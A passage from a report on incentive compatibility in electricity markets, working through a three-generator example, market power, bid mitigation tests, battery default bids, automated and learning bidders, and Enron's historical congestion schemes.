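# Incentive compatibility in electricity markets with autonomous AI bidders

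## How electricity markets set prices, and what incentive compatibility means

An electricity market is a set of rules that determines which power plants run, when batteries charge and discharge, and what everyone pays or receives. Generators, battery owners and some large consumers submit bids. A system operator, the body that keeps supply and demand in balance and the network within safe limits, picks the cheapest combination of bids that meets demand. A pricing rule then sets payments based on the accepted bids. The operator sees the bids but not what each plant actually costs to run, so false bids can lead it to choose a combination that isn't the cheapest. A market is incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting its true costs and capabilities.

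Software now writes many of these bids. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), in its *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026*, counted 5.4 million revised bids in Australia's main market in 2020 and 73 million in 2025, and attributes the growth to automated bidding. A program that revises its bids every few minutes may be able to exploit a flaw in the rules that a human trader would overlook or find too tedious to exploit. Electricity is better documented than other infrastructure markets, such as gas and water, because its central auctions clear as often as every five minutes and leave a detailed record of bids, prices and network limits.

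### Why power trades by auction

Electricity supply has to equal demand at every instant and at every point of the network, or the grid becomes unstable and blackouts can follow. The economist Frank Wolak, in *Wholesale electricity market design*, lists why this is hard to achieve through ordinary trade. A plant cannot exceed its capacity, however high the price goes. Storage is expensive to build and returns less energy than it takes in. Power travels over lines with limited capacity. Most households and businesses pay a retail price that doesn't change with the hourly wholesale price, so they have no reason to cut back when power is scarce. A seller that raises its price at such times may therefore lose few sales, because customers don't use much less and rivals already at full capacity can't produce more.

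Large batteries have loosened the storage constraint since Wolak wrote, but the other constraints remain. According to the AER, 5.9 gigawatts of batteries entered the Australian market between 2021 and 2025.

Buyers and sellers also cannot leave for a better-run market, because every supplier uses the same wires, so regulators have to write the rules. Wolak advises them to assume that participants will exploit any rule they can for profit, and to judge each rule by what happens when they do.

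### One market day

US markets have the clearest sequence. *Electricity market design* (Cramton, 2017) describes their core as a day-ahead market that schedules plants and a real-time market that dispatches them. On the day before delivery, generators submit an offer curve for each hour, stating how much they will supply at each price. They can also state what it costs to start a unit and to keep it running before it delivers any power. Electricity retailers submit demand curves. The operator then computes the schedule that meets demand in all 24 hours at the lowest total stated cost without overloading any line.

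That schedule is a financial commitment and does not oblige a plant to generate. A unit may break down overnight or the wind forecast may change, so the operator solves the problem again in real time with the plants, demand and lines it actually has. The result is the dispatch, the set of instructions for how much each plant, battery or flexible load should produce or consume.

A generator buys or sells any difference between its day-ahead sales and its actual output at the real-time price. In Wolak's example, a generator sells 50 MWh in the day-ahead market at $60 per MWh, earning $3,000. If it delivers only 40 MWh when the real-time price is $70 per MWh, it must buy the missing 10 MWh for $700, leaving it with $2,300. If it delivers 55 MWh, it sells the extra 5 MWh at the real-time price.

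The operator also buys reserves and other balancing services, which are capacity kept ready to raise or lower output when a plant fails or a forecast is wrong. A plant cannot sell energy from capacity it holds in reserve, so US operators schedule energy and reserves in a single calculation. If energy sells at 40 dollars and a plant offers it at 30, each megawatt held in reserve costs the plant 10 dollars in lost profit. The operator will therefore schedule that megawatt for energy unless the reserve price reaches 10 dollars.

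European markets handle these tasks separately. Companies mostly decide for themselves which units to start, a common day-ahead auction sets prices for whole countries or large zones, participants adjust their positions in intraday trading, and operators buy reserves separately. The day-ahead auction has cleared in 15-minute intervals since the delivery day of 1 October 2025, according to the Single Day-Ahead Coupling (2025), the body that links Europe's national auctions.

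Australia's National Electricity Market uses only a real-time auction. The *Spot Market Operations Timetable* (2025), published by the market operator AEMO, sets the bid deadline at 12:30 on the day before trading. The prices in each generator's ten bands are then fixed, but the generator can still move volume between bands until dispatch. Such a change is called a rebid and must include a brief, verifiable and specific reason. The market settles every five minutes, or 288 times a day, whereas until 2021 it settled every half hour. This suits automated bidders because they can make frequent decisions and get quick feedback on each one.

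### A market with three generators

The rest of this report uses a small example. Demand is 100 MW for one hour and does not react to price. Generators A, B and C can each produce up to 60 MW, at costs of 20, 40 and 70 euros per MWh. For now, all three bid their costs.

| Generator | Capacity | Cost and bid per MWh | Sells | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 MW | €20 | 60 MWh | €2,400 | €1,200 |
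| B | 60 MW | €40 | 40 MWh | €1,600 | €0 |
| C | 60 MW | €70 | 0 MWh | €0 | €0 |

The operator accepts bids from cheapest to most expensive until it has 100 MW. A sells all of its 60 MW and B sells 40 MW. In a uniform-price auction, every accepted seller receives the same price, set by the most expensive bid needed. Here that is B's bid, so the price is 40 euros and buyers pay 4,000 euros. Producing the power costs 2,800 euros, and no other way of meeting demand costs less.

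Paying each seller its own offer price, known as pay-as-bid, would give A a reason to bid above its cost, though it may seem less wasteful than paying A 40 euros for power that costs 20. A would make no profit by bidding its true cost, so it would try to guess B's bid and place its own just below. Karaca (2020), in *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games*, a doctoral thesis on electricity auctions, points out two drawbacks. The operator minimises the sum of inflated bids instead of true costs, and bidders spend resources on learning how to bid. Several European balancing markets nonetheless use pay-as-bid.

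Uniform pricing removes the need to guess, at least for a small seller. If a generator D joins with 1 MW and a cost of 35 euros, A sells 60 MW, D sells 1 and B sells 39, and the price is still 40. D earns 5 euros, and it would earn the same if it bid 25 or 39. If it bids 45, it does not run and loses the 5 euros it would have earned. If D's true cost were 45 instead, it would stay off and earn nothing by bidding truthfully, but by bidding 30 it would run, receive 40 and lose 5. Some false bids therefore do as well as the truth, but none does better, because D's bid determines only whether it runs and another generator's bid sets the price it receives.

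That argument depends on its last sentence. Economists call a participant in D's position a price-taker, and Karaca notes that locational and uniform prices reward truthful bids only under this assumption, which often fails in practice. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* (2025), by staff of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), the country's rule-maker, similarly says that Australia's market design works provided that a generator cannot predict its competitors' offers or collude with them to set the price. Even D is not a price-taker in the occasional hour when its single megawatt is the last one needed. B is not a price-taker in the example, because its own offer sets the price and the next offer up is C's at 70, so B can overbid profitably.

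### What counts as incentive compatible

The definition comes in two strengths. Write *u*(*b*, *r*) for the profit a participant earns when it bids *b* and its rivals bid *r*, and let *c* be its truthful bid. The strong version, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires that

*u*(*c*, *r*) ≥ *u*(*b*, *r*) for every possible *b* and every possible *r*.

Bidding truthfully is then a participant's best choice whatever the others bid, so it doesn't need to predict their bids. The weaker version requires the inequality to hold only when *r* consists of truthful bids. Truth-telling is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only its own bid. If a participant suspects its rivals of misreporting, the weaker version doesn't guarantee that truthful bidding is its best choice.

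The difference between the two versions probably matters more now that some bidders are automated. A program that learns by trial and error faces rivals whose bids keep changing, often because those rivals are learning too. Only the strong version ensures that truthful bidding remains the program's best choice however its rivals bid.

Both versions concern one participant acting alone. Karaca stresses that a rule can satisfy the strong version and still reward a group that misreports together, and that no rule can prevent all bidders from raising their bids at once.

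Three other properties usually appear alongside incentive compatibility. A market is efficient if it meets demand at the lowest true cost. Truthful bids make this possible. If A reported a cost of 45 euros, the operator would run B at 60 MW and A at only 40, and the true cost would rise from 2,800 to 3,200 euros even though the operator had correctly minimized the reported cost. Voluntary participation, or individual rationality, means that nobody loses money by taking part. B, with zero profit, meets this standard only because the example leaves out start-up costs. If starting its unit cost B 500 euros, a price of 40 would not cover that. Many markets add a side payment in such cases, which creates incentives of its own. Budget balance means that the operator does not pay out more than it collects.

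These properties can conflict. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment ensures truthful bidding in the strong sense, but according to *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019), it can leave the operator with a deficit.

A battery's true cost is harder to determine than a gas plant's, which is mostly fuel. A battery burns no fuel, and a large part of its cost of selling now is the revenue it gives up by not selling later, which nobody knows in advance. Two owners of identical batteries can honestly bid very different prices because their forecasts differ. An outsider who sees a high battery bid therefore cannot easily tell whether it reflects a cautious forecast or an attempt to raise the price.

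### When prices differ by location

The example so far has ignored the network. Now assume that A and B are in the west, C and all 100 MW of demand are in the east, and the line between the two regions can carry only 80 MW. The cheapest plan is no longer possible because it required A and B to send 100 MW east. A now produces 60 MW, B 20 MW and C the remaining 20 MW, which raises the true cost to 3,400 euros.

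The locational marginal price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at a given point of the network, given line limits. One more megawatt-hour in the west would come from B, at 40 euros. One more in the east would have to come from C, at 70 euros, because the line is full. Buyers in the east therefore pay 7,000 euros. A receives 2,400 euros, B 800 and C 1,400, a total of 4,600. The remaining 2,400 euros come from the price difference of 30 euros on each of the 80 MWh that crossed the line.

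This money stays with the operator, so a congested line normally produces a surplus, which more than satisfies budget balance. Australia calls this surplus the settlement residue. Australian prices differ between regions instead of between individual points, but the residue is calculated the same way. AEMO auctions the rights to future residues, which companies use to insure themselves against price differences between regions. The residue can turn negative when power flows from a higher-priced region to a lower-priced one.

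Real networks have thousands of points and many loops, and operators find the prices by solving one large optimisation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, set out a standard form of it. The operator minimises the sum of each generator's bid times its output, subject to two main sets of constraints: at every node, local production minus what flows out must equal local demand, and no line may carry more than its limit. Further equations describe how power divides among parallel paths. The price λₙ at node *n* is the amount by which the minimum cost rises if demand there rises by one unit. A generator *i* at that node earns

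πᵢ = λₙqᵢ − Cᵢ(qᵢ),

its price times its output, minus its true cost. Both λₙ and qᵢ come out of an optimisation that takes the generator's own bid as an input. Truthful bidding is safe when λₙ would hardly move if the bid changed. A full line makes that less likely, since it cuts the east off from every further megawatt in the west and leaves C without a competitor for the last 20 MW.

A European-style zonal market would treat west and east as one place. It would set a price of 40 and schedule A for 60 MW and B for 40. The operator would then find that 20 MW cannot get through, order B down and C up, and compensate them outside the auction, which is called redispatch. Wolak puts the cost of redispatch in 2017 at over 1 billion euros in Germany and more than 400 million in Great Britain. Redispatch also weakens the incentive to bid honestly. If C knows that the operator will need it and will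 pay whatever it offered, it has little reason to offer 70.

California moved from zonal to locational prices on 1 April 2009. Wolak compared the periods before and after, adjusting for output and fuel prices, and estimated that the variable cost of power from fossil fuels fell by 2.1 per cent, or roughly 105 million dollars a year. This gives a sense of how much a market can save by changing prices and schedules without changing the transmission lines, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other change that year as a cause.

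### The software that writes the bids

An automated bidder is software that decides some or all of a bid with little or no human intervention. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) uses nearly this definition and reports that such software now makes the vast majority of rebids by renewable plants and batteries. The category includes anything from a ten-line script to a neural network, and these produce bids in quite different ways.

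Fixed-rule software follows written instructions, such as moving a solar farm's output to a higher price band if the forecast price falls below zero. Anyone can read such a rule and see what it will do, but they can't always see how two rules will interact. The AEMC staff give the example of two booksellers on Amazon. One priced a biology textbook at 1.27 times its competitors' average, and the other priced it at 0.9983 times the lowest rival price. Each round of updates multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it eventually reached $23 million.

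An optimiser computes the bid that maximises expected profit, given a forecast and a list of constraints. Fluence (2026), which sells a bidding system called Mosaic, told the Australian government that its product uses machine learning to forecast prices and then optimises within limits set by market rules, the physical plant and the customer's traders. The AEMC staff describe the same two steps. Fluence says human traders are on shift around the clock and set the strategy, but the AEMC staff had heard of companies that leave the auto-bidder without any trader overnight. The extent of human involvement remains uncertain, because Fluence was arguing against new legislation at the time and the AEMC staff had only hearsay.

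How truthfully an optimiser bids depends on what it treats as fixed. If it takes the forecast price as given, its owner is in effect a price-taker, and the best bid is the true cost, including any later revenue given up. But an optimiser can also contain a model of the auction and search for the bid that shifts the price most profitably. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou note that researchers for years modelled strategic generators this way, as a two-level problem in which the generator maximises profit at the upper level and the operator minimises cost at the lower level.

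In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its actions by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, here usually profit, and it doesn't need a model of the auction. The bidders that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulate observe their own output and profit and the price at every node. They do not observe their rivals' bids, and they start with no knowledge of the network or the market rules. They are learning bidders in the full sense because they learn the strategy itself from experience, whereas a system like Mosaic learns only the forecast. If a rule makes misreporting profitable, such a program may learn to misreport even if nobody intended it to. It is unclear how many of these programs trade real power. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou write that market participants increasingly experiment with learning-based strategies, while Fluence says that the systems now in use in Australia are fundamentally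 different.

The newest bidders are agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They have general knowledge from their training on text and can reason about a market they have never traded in. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares one such agent with random bids and with a simple learning program in simulated auctions between neighbours who trade their own power. The program mostly repeats its best price so far and occasionally tries another. The language-model agent traded more energy in the early rounds because it did not have to explore first. When the environment changed, the simple learner's results dropped sharply and the agent's held up better. However, the market was small and the opponent weak, and wholesale auctions are much harder. Research on those has also begun.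 The review *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 on language-model agents that generate bidding strategies and simulate electricity markets.

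## Market power and the rules that limit bids

In the three-generator example, B earns nothing by bidding its true cost of 40 euros. If it bids 69.99 instead, just below C, it still sells 40 MW and the price rises to just under 70 euros. B then earns about 1,200 euros, A earns another 1,800 without changing its bid, and buyers pay about 7,000 euros instead of 4,000. The same plants run and the power still costs 2,800 euros to produce, so the extra 3,000 euros is purely a transfer from buyers to sellers.

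Similarly, if B bids honestly and A bids just under 70, B sells 60 MW, A sells 40 MW, and A's profit rises from 1,200 to 2,000 euros. A's high bid also wastes money, because B produces 20 MWh that A could have produced for half the cost. Each generator would prefer the other to raise the price, because A earns 3,000 euros if B does it and B earns 1,800 if A does.

Generators A and B both have market power, meaning that each can profitably move the price by changing its own bid or output. A supplier is pivotal if demand cannot be met without its capacity. Neither A nor B is pivotal alone, because any two of the three generators can supply 120 MW, but they are jointly pivotal because C alone can supply only 60 MW. If one company bought both A and B, it could offer all their capacity just below C's bid and earn 4,200 euros. It could also shut B and offer A at the highest price the market allows.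 C would then sell 60 MW, and the last 40 MW would have to come from A at that price. With a price cap of 1,000 euros, the company would earn 39,200 euros this way. Withholding B's capacity earns more than undercutting C at any cap above 125 euros.

### How large a markup pays

Real suppliers face rivals with long lists of offers, so economists work with residual demand, which is what remains for a firm at each price after its rivals' offers. If total demand is *D* and rivals offer *S*(*p*) at price *p*, the firm's residual demand is

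*R*(*p*) = *D* − *S*(*p*).

When the firm pushes the price up by one euro, it gains a euro on every megawatt-hour it still sells. It also loses sales to its rivals, and on each lost megawatt-hour it gives up the margin *p* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of its last unit of output. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal:

*p* − *c* = *R*(*p*) / *S*′(*p*).

Here *S*′(*p*) is the number of megawatts that rivals add for each extra euro in the price. The markup therefore rises with the quantity the firm sells and falls with its rivals' responsiveness. If a firm sells 500 MW and its rivals add 20 MW per euro, its best markup is 25 euros. A firm selling 50 MW against the same rivals would choose 2.50 euros. If the rivals are nearly at full capacity and can add only 5 MW per euro, the large firm's best markup is 100 euros. The same company can therefore have almost no market power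 at three in the morning and a great deal on a hot evening, when its rivals have little spare capacity.

This calculation takes the rivals' offers as given, but rivals can reason in the same way. In *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (1989), Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer studied firms that each choose a whole offer curve before they know demand. In a supply function equilibrium, each firm's curve is its best response to the others' curves at every level of demand.

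The simplest case has two identical firms with constant cost *c* and ample capacity, facing demand that does not react to price. Suppose one firm offers *k* megawatts for every euro by which the price exceeds *c*. The other firm then satisfies the markup condition by selling *R* = *k*(*p* − *c*), which is the same curve. This holds for any *k*. If demand is 600 MW, a *k* of 30 gives a markup of 10 euros and a *k* of 10 gives a markup of 30, and in both cases neither firm can gain by changing its offer alone. The theory therefore often yields a range of prices instead of one. Capacity limits and price caps narrow the range, but they do not explain how competitors might settle near its top without an agreement, which is the problem of tacit collusion.

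Richard Green and David Newbery applied the theory to England and Wales, where privatisation had left two companies dominating generation, in *Competition in the British Electricity Spot Market* (1992). They calculated that equilibrium prices would be well above marginal cost, although some had expected the two companies to compete hard in the daily auction. They also calculated that splitting the two companies into five would have produced much better results.

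### Contracts as a restraint

A generator that has already sold its output at a fixed price gains little from a high spot price. If it has sold *F* megawatt-hours in advance, only the remainder earns the spot price, and the condition becomes

*p* − *c* = (*R*(*p*) − *F*) / *S*′(*p*).

Suppose B sold its 40 MWh last month at 45 euros. It makes 200 euros whatever the spot price is, so it gains nothing by overbidding. If it had sold 50 MWh and produced only 40, it would have to buy 10 at the spot price and would benefit from a low price. The *2025 State of the Market Report* by ISO New England's External Market Monitor makes the same point but adds that some incentive to withhold may remain, because high spot prices eventually raise the price of new contracts.

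Companies that also buy power for retail customers have a similar reason for restraint. Pacific Gas & Electric was California's largest generation owner in the summer of 1998, but it bought more power than it sold, so it had no incentive to raise prices.

Contracts weaken the incentive to raise prices, and no one has to estimate a plant's costs for them to work. But they restrain an automated bidder only if its owner includes them in the program's objective. A learning bidder rewarded only for spot revenue will treat every megawatt as uncontracted and may raise prices even when its owner gains nothing.

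### What market power cost California

High prices alone do not prove market power, because expensive fuel or a real shortage can also cause them. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, separated these causes for June 1998 to October 2000. They estimated what the price would have been in each hour if every firm had acted as a price-taker, and compared it with the actual price.

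The study started with metered demand across the whole system and subtracted imports and nuclear, renewable and hydroelectric output. Plants burning fossil fuel, nearly all of it natural gas, covered the rest. The study calculated each of these plants' marginal cost from its fuel efficiency, the price of fuel, its variable operating costs and, in part of southern California, the price of pollution permits. Plants also break down without warning, so the study simulated random outages 100 times for every hour. The competitive price was the marginal cost of the last plant needed. The study took the actual price from the main day-ahead market, which handled about 85 per cent of trade.

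Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Higher production costs explain 21 per cent of the increase. Another 20 per cent is extra profit that cheaper plants would have made even under perfect competition, because the last plant needed had become more expensive to run. The remaining 59 per cent, or about $4.1 billion, came from market power. Market power accounted for 25 per cent of all spending in the summer of 1998 and 50 per cent in the summer of 2000.

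Borenstein and colleagues found prices close to competitive levels in the low-demand months of the first two years. Residual demand analysis would lead us to expect this, because rivals with spare capacity supply much more when the price rises. The summer markups arose without a dominant firm. In July 1999, five companies each owned between roughly 2,900 and 4,100 MW of fossil-fuel capacity in a system several times that size.

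California was a net exporter in only 17 of the 22,681 hours studied, which weakens the objection that generators simply charged what they could have earned by selling in neighbouring states. A more serious problem is that the method attributes every departure from the competitive price to market power, even those caused by mistakes, poor dispatch or design flaws of the kind that the trading company Enron exploited. Borenstein and colleagues reply that prices stayed near cost for long periods, which would not have happened if such faults had raised prices all the time. They also chose assumptions that tended to understate market power. The totals are therefore good evidence that the problem was large, though they do not show which firms caused it or whether any cooperated.

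### Price caps and bid mitigation

The simplest limit on bids is a price cap. California's cap is $1,000 per MWh, and it rises to $2,000 when a verified cost or a benchmark price from trading outside the auction exceeds $1,000. The cap stayed at $1,000 throughout 2025, according to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by the monitoring department of California's system operator. It rose to $2,000 for many hours during a cold spell in January 2024.

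A cap has to exceed the cost of the most expensive plant the system might need and let prices rise in a genuine shortage, so on ordinary days it leaves a lot of room to bid above cost. In the congested version of the example, the line from west to east carries 80 MW and only C can supply the last 20 MW in the east. With a cap of 1,000 euros, C could earn 18,600 euros in an hour, and eastern buyers would pay 100,000 euros instead of 7,000.

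US operators use bid mitigation, which replaces a bid with an estimate of the bidder's cost when tests show that the bidder has market power. The tests differ between markets.

California's software identifies full lines and checks whether enough suppliers compete to relieve each one. The basic measure is the residual supply index, which is the supply left after removing the largest suppliers, divided by demand. An index below 1 means the removed suppliers are jointly pivotal. In the congested east, removing C alone leaves 80 MW to meet a demand of 100 MW, an index of 0.8. California and PJM, the operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, test by removing three suppliers, because a few large sellers may keep prices up together even when no single one is indispensable.

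If a line fails the test, the software lowers the relevant bids to the system-wide energy price or to the unit's default energy bid, whichever is higher. For a gas plant, the default bid is its estimated marginal cost plus 10 per cent. C's default would be 77 euros, so a bid of 1,000 would become 77. The software does this automatically before dispatch, and the market clears with the lower bid.

PJM depends heavily on this kind of protection. In the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, rates the structure of local energy markets as uncompetitive but participants' behaviour and the overall results as competitive. The protection may have gaps, however. GridBeyond, an energy software company, reports that the monitor wants PJM to use the cost-based offer whenever it commits a resource that fails the three-supplier test,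 which implies that some of these resources still run on other offers.

New York and New England use conduct-and-impact tests, which leave sellers more freedom. In New England, the software first checks whether the seller is pivotal or the unit is in a congested area. The conduct test then compares the offer with the unit's reference level, an estimate of what it would offer under competition. If the offer exceeds that level by more than a set threshold, the impact test calculates whether it raises the market price by more than a second threshold. If the offer fails both tests, the software replaces it and the unit's start-up and other cost offers with their reference levels for the whole hour. Some offers, such as those from plants that the operator must run for local reliability, skip the impact test because inflating them mainly raises side payments rather than the market price.

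The thresholds can be loose. Outside New York City, an offer in New York can generally exceed the reference level by 100 dollars or 300 per cent, whichever is lower. Under the same rule in euros, C could bid 170 without failing the conduct test, and eastern buyers would pay 17,000 euros for an hour that should cost 7,000. Potomac Economics (2025), New York's market monitor, calls these thresholds relatively high and suggests that some congested areas may need tighter ones.

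Tighter thresholds also catch more honest bidders. New England opened a day-ahead reserve market in March 2025 in which offers could fail the conduct test at little more than $2 per MWh. The cost of honouring a reserve sale often exceeded $20, so a seller could reasonably ask for more than $2 to cover the risk. ISO New England's External Market Monitor found that mitigation was frequent, often occurred when supply was not tight, and disproportionately affected small suppliers that were unlikely to have market power. The operator has proposed a minimum impact threshold of $3. Software errors can also cause honest bids to be lowered. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reported that its software had wrongly classified some lines as uncompetitive and lowered too many bids in the five-minute market.

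### How often mitigation changes a bid

The 2025 figures come from CAISO's report and from the *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026) by ISO New England's internal monitor. The western real-time market in the table covers California and much of the western United States.

| Market in 2025 | When suppliers were pivotal | Bids that mitigation lowered | Average markup over estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
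| California, day-ahead | 23 hours, with the three largest suppliers removed | 28% of the 3,855 MW subject to mitigation in an average hour | 12% |
| Western real-time, 15-minute | 1.5% of intervals, with the three largest suppliers removed | 19% of the 5,217 MW subject to mitigation on average | Under $3 per MWh in every month |
| New England, real-time | 32.6% of five-minute intervals, with one supplier removed | 399 unit-hours out of 1.9 million in both the day-ahead and real-time markets | 5.9% |

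The rows are only roughly comparable. Even within New England, the external monitor found a pivotal supplier in 16 per cent of hours, about half the internal monitor's share of intervals, partly because the two treat nuclear plants and available supply differently. The external monitor also reports mitigation in 2.6 per cent of hours. That is much higher than you would expect from 399 unit-hours, because the monitor counts every hour in which at least one unit had its bid replaced.

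In California's day-ahead market, mitigation had little effect on which plants ran. CAISO estimates that lower bids added at most 27 MW of dispatch in an average hour. Competition also improved. The three largest suppliers were jointly pivotal in 176 hours in 2024, and new batteries and lower demand helped reduce that to 23.

Mitigation may be rare because sellers bid close to cost, or because they bid well above cost but stay below the thresholds. The first explanation fits the average markups better. New England's markup of 5.9 per cent is below the market's tightest mitigation threshold of 10 per cent, and ISO New England found no significant tendency for markups to rise when supply was tight. California's markup of 12 per cent is higher, but it depends on the assumptions of a simulation that lowers the energy bids of all generators and imports and also cuts start-up costs to competitive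 levels. When the monitors replaced only the energy bids of gas plants, the markup was 1.7 per cent.

### Bidders that learn the thresholds

Mitigation limits the profit from a false bid, but it does not make the truthful bid the best one. In the congested example, C sets the eastern price and earns nothing if it bids its true cost of 70 euros per MWh. If it bids 1,000 and California's rule cuts that to 77, it sells 20 MWh and earns 140 euros. The main deterrent to bidding high all the time should be the sales C would lose in hours when it faces competition.

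A conduct test gives a learning bidder a clearer target. Suppose C's reference level is 70 and its threshold is 170, and a program tries bids of 100, 130, 160 and 190 in similar hours. Its profit rises to 1,800 euros at 160 and falls to zero at 190, because the operator resets the bid to the reference level. The program has found the approximate limit in four attempts and lost only one hour's markup. An optimiser may not need to experiment, since its designers can read the thresholds in the market rules and enter them as constraints. The threshold then acts as a price cap specific to that bidder.

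A program has no such target under the three-supplier test, because the result depends on who owns the available capacity, not the bid price. The program could still learn to predict when it will fail the test, or find a part of the offer that the test does not cover. For example, it could report less available capacity, which a rule that only replaces prices cannot correct.

California's start-up bids show how sellers behave near a known limit. Gas plants generally cannot bid more than 125 per cent of their estimated start-up cost. In 2025, bids above 120 per cent of that estimate covered 45 per cent of start-up capacity in the real-time market in CAISO's own area. For the cost of running at minimum output, which has the same cap, the share was 29 per cent. Many sellers, with or without software, seem more likely to be treating the permitted margin as available profit than making up for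 estimates that are too low, because few asked for a higher limit. Requests that needed manual review came from only eight units on three days, and automated requests came from a single unit on 11 days.

Energy bids in New England show less sign of this. The internal monitor estimates that sellers priced 1.3 per cent of capacity out of the real-time market by offering it above cost, and the share did not rise when reserves were low. The external monitor found especially little of this withholding in the hours of highest demand, when it would have been most profitable. These results count against widespread exploitation of the thresholds in 2025. They are less informative about whether a few programs raise their bids only in selected hours, because the figures combine automated and human bidders.

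ISO New England's External Market Monitor observes that a supplier can use its market power only if it can predict when it will be pivotal, and that timely information helps it predict this. Bidding software is built to make such forecasts. The monitor expects more opportunities to use market power as companies acquire more plants, old generators close and imports from Canada fall. It supports a review of the thresholds and the cost estimates behind them.

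### The cost of a battery

A monitor can roughly check a gas plant's reference level against fuel prices and the plant's efficiency. A battery's reference level is harder to check because its cost is mostly the revenue it gives up from a later sale, which has to be forecast.

Suppose two owners each have one megawatt-hour stored in the afternoon. Both expect an evening price of 80 euros on a normal day and 500 if a large plant fails. The first puts the chance of a failure at 5 per cent and the second at 30 per cent. Ignoring wear and energy losses, their honest bids are 101 and 206 euros. An evening price of 80 euros would not prove the second owner wrong or dishonest. A monitor would need many such days to tell a pessimistic forecast from an attempt to raise the price.

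California uses a formula to avoid judging individual forecasts. A battery that can discharge for four hours receives a default bid based on the day's fourth-highest hourly price in the day-ahead market. If the four highest prices are 110, 95, 85 and 70 euros per megawatt-hour, the battery would ideally sell in those four hours. Selling a megawatt-hour at another time means giving up the least valuable of these sales, so the opportunity cost is 70 euros.

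The formula's weakness is that it produces one figure for the entire day. In the afternoon the figure can be too low, and mitigation may empty a battery before the evening hours when the grid needs it most. Later in the evening, few good opportunities to sell remain, so the true opportunity cost falls, but the default bid stays the same. This is also when batteries are most likely to have market power. CAISO's monitors tested defaults that were 20 to 30 per cent higher from midday to early evening and lower by a similar amount for the rest of the night, and found that dispatch could improve significantly. They recommend letting the default vary by time of day.

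Batteries elsewhere in the western real-time market have no standard formula for default bids, so each owner negotiates a default bid with the operator and its monitors. Hybrid plants, such as a solar farm and a battery that bid as one unit, face no mitigation because CAISO has not developed a default bid for them. Australia's market has no default bids, so batteries there can bid up to the price cap.

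A default based on market prices is also somewhat circular. In 2025, storage and hybrid plants set the price in an estimated 37 per cent of 15-minute intervals in the western market. If batteries bid above their true opportunity cost in the day-ahead market, they can raise the prices from which California calculates their real-time defaults, and the official estimate of their cost then includes the markup. Borenstein and colleagues faced a similar problem in their California study, because market power may also have raised the price of a generator's best alternative sale.

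So far, mitigation has changed relatively few battery bids. Batteries accounted for 43 per cent of the bids subject to mitigation in California's day-ahead market in 2025, an average of about 1,620 MW per hour, of which the software lowered only about 430 MW. CAISO describes the effect on battery dispatch as very low. But the software compares each bid with the default, so if the formula sets the evening default too high, an inflated bid would pass as competitive and these figures would not reveal it.

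Automation could make verification easier when the bidding software records its price forecasts. An optimiser that forecasts prices before calculating a bid can store both, and a monitor could compare months of forecasts with actual prices to see whether the forecasts consistently run high. A reinforcement-learning bidder may go straight from market data to a bid without producing a price forecast, which would leave the monitor with only the bid to examine.

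## Manipulation across linked markets, guaranteed payments and demand baselines

Bid mitigation catches bids that are too high, but in 2010 a JPMorgan subsidiary made millions of dollars in California with the lowest bids the rules allowed. Its gas plants offered to pay the system operator $30 per megawatt-hour to take some of their output. The plants lost money in the energy market, but the low bids got them scheduled, and a scheduled plant could claim a second payment worth far more than the loss.

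Participants in electricity markets can earn separate payments from trading energy a day ahead and in real time, relieving congested lines, cost guarantees, and using less power than usual. If one of these payments depends on a quantity that a participant can change cheaply in another part of the market, truthful bidding may no longer be the participant's best choice. This can be true even for participants too small to move any price.

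### False congestion in California

California opened its wholesale market in 1998 with separate prices for large zones and a charge for using the lines between them. Companies told the operator in advance where they would put power into the network and where they would take it out. If these schedules would have overloaded a line, the operator charged the companies that added to the flow and paid those that scheduled power in the opposite direction. The payments therefore depended on what companies said they would do, and the operator could see only the part of each transaction that crossed its own network.

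The energy company Enron exploited this. Its lawyers described the schemes in memos from December 2000, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale electricity markets, published in May 2002. In a scheme that traders called Death Star, Enron scheduled power through California against the direction of the congestion and collected the payment for relieving it. It then scheduled the same power back to its starting point over lines outside the operator's control. The two schedules cancelled out, so no power moved and the line stayed as congested as before. If relief pays 30 euros per MWh, a false schedule of 20 MW earns 600 euros an hour, minus the fee for the outside lines.

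Enron also overstated its customers' demand in one zone and understated it in another, a scheme known as Load Shift. The false figures made a line look congested. Enron could then collect payments for shifting the demand back, and the transmission rights it owned on the line became more valuable.

The cost of these schemes is hard to separate from the costs of the other causes of California's crisis. The $4.1 billion that Borenstein and colleagues attributed to market power may include some of the schemes' cost.

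In response to Enron's schemes, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave FERC broad authority to prohibit manipulation, according to the commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). California also replaced its zones with locational prices in 2009, but these don't stop circular schedules by themselves. A company that imports power at one border point and exports it at another still earns the price difference between them, even if the power returns by an outside route. The operator therefore also has to find and reject schedules that start and end in the same place.

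### Bidding around predictable congestion

In a zonal market with local redispatch, generators can profit from congestion without submitting a false schedule. As Lion Hirth and Ingmar Schlecht explain in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, the law has often required generators to take part in redispatch in exchange for reimbursement of their costs. Many recent proposals would replace this requirement with a second market in which generators bid their own prices.

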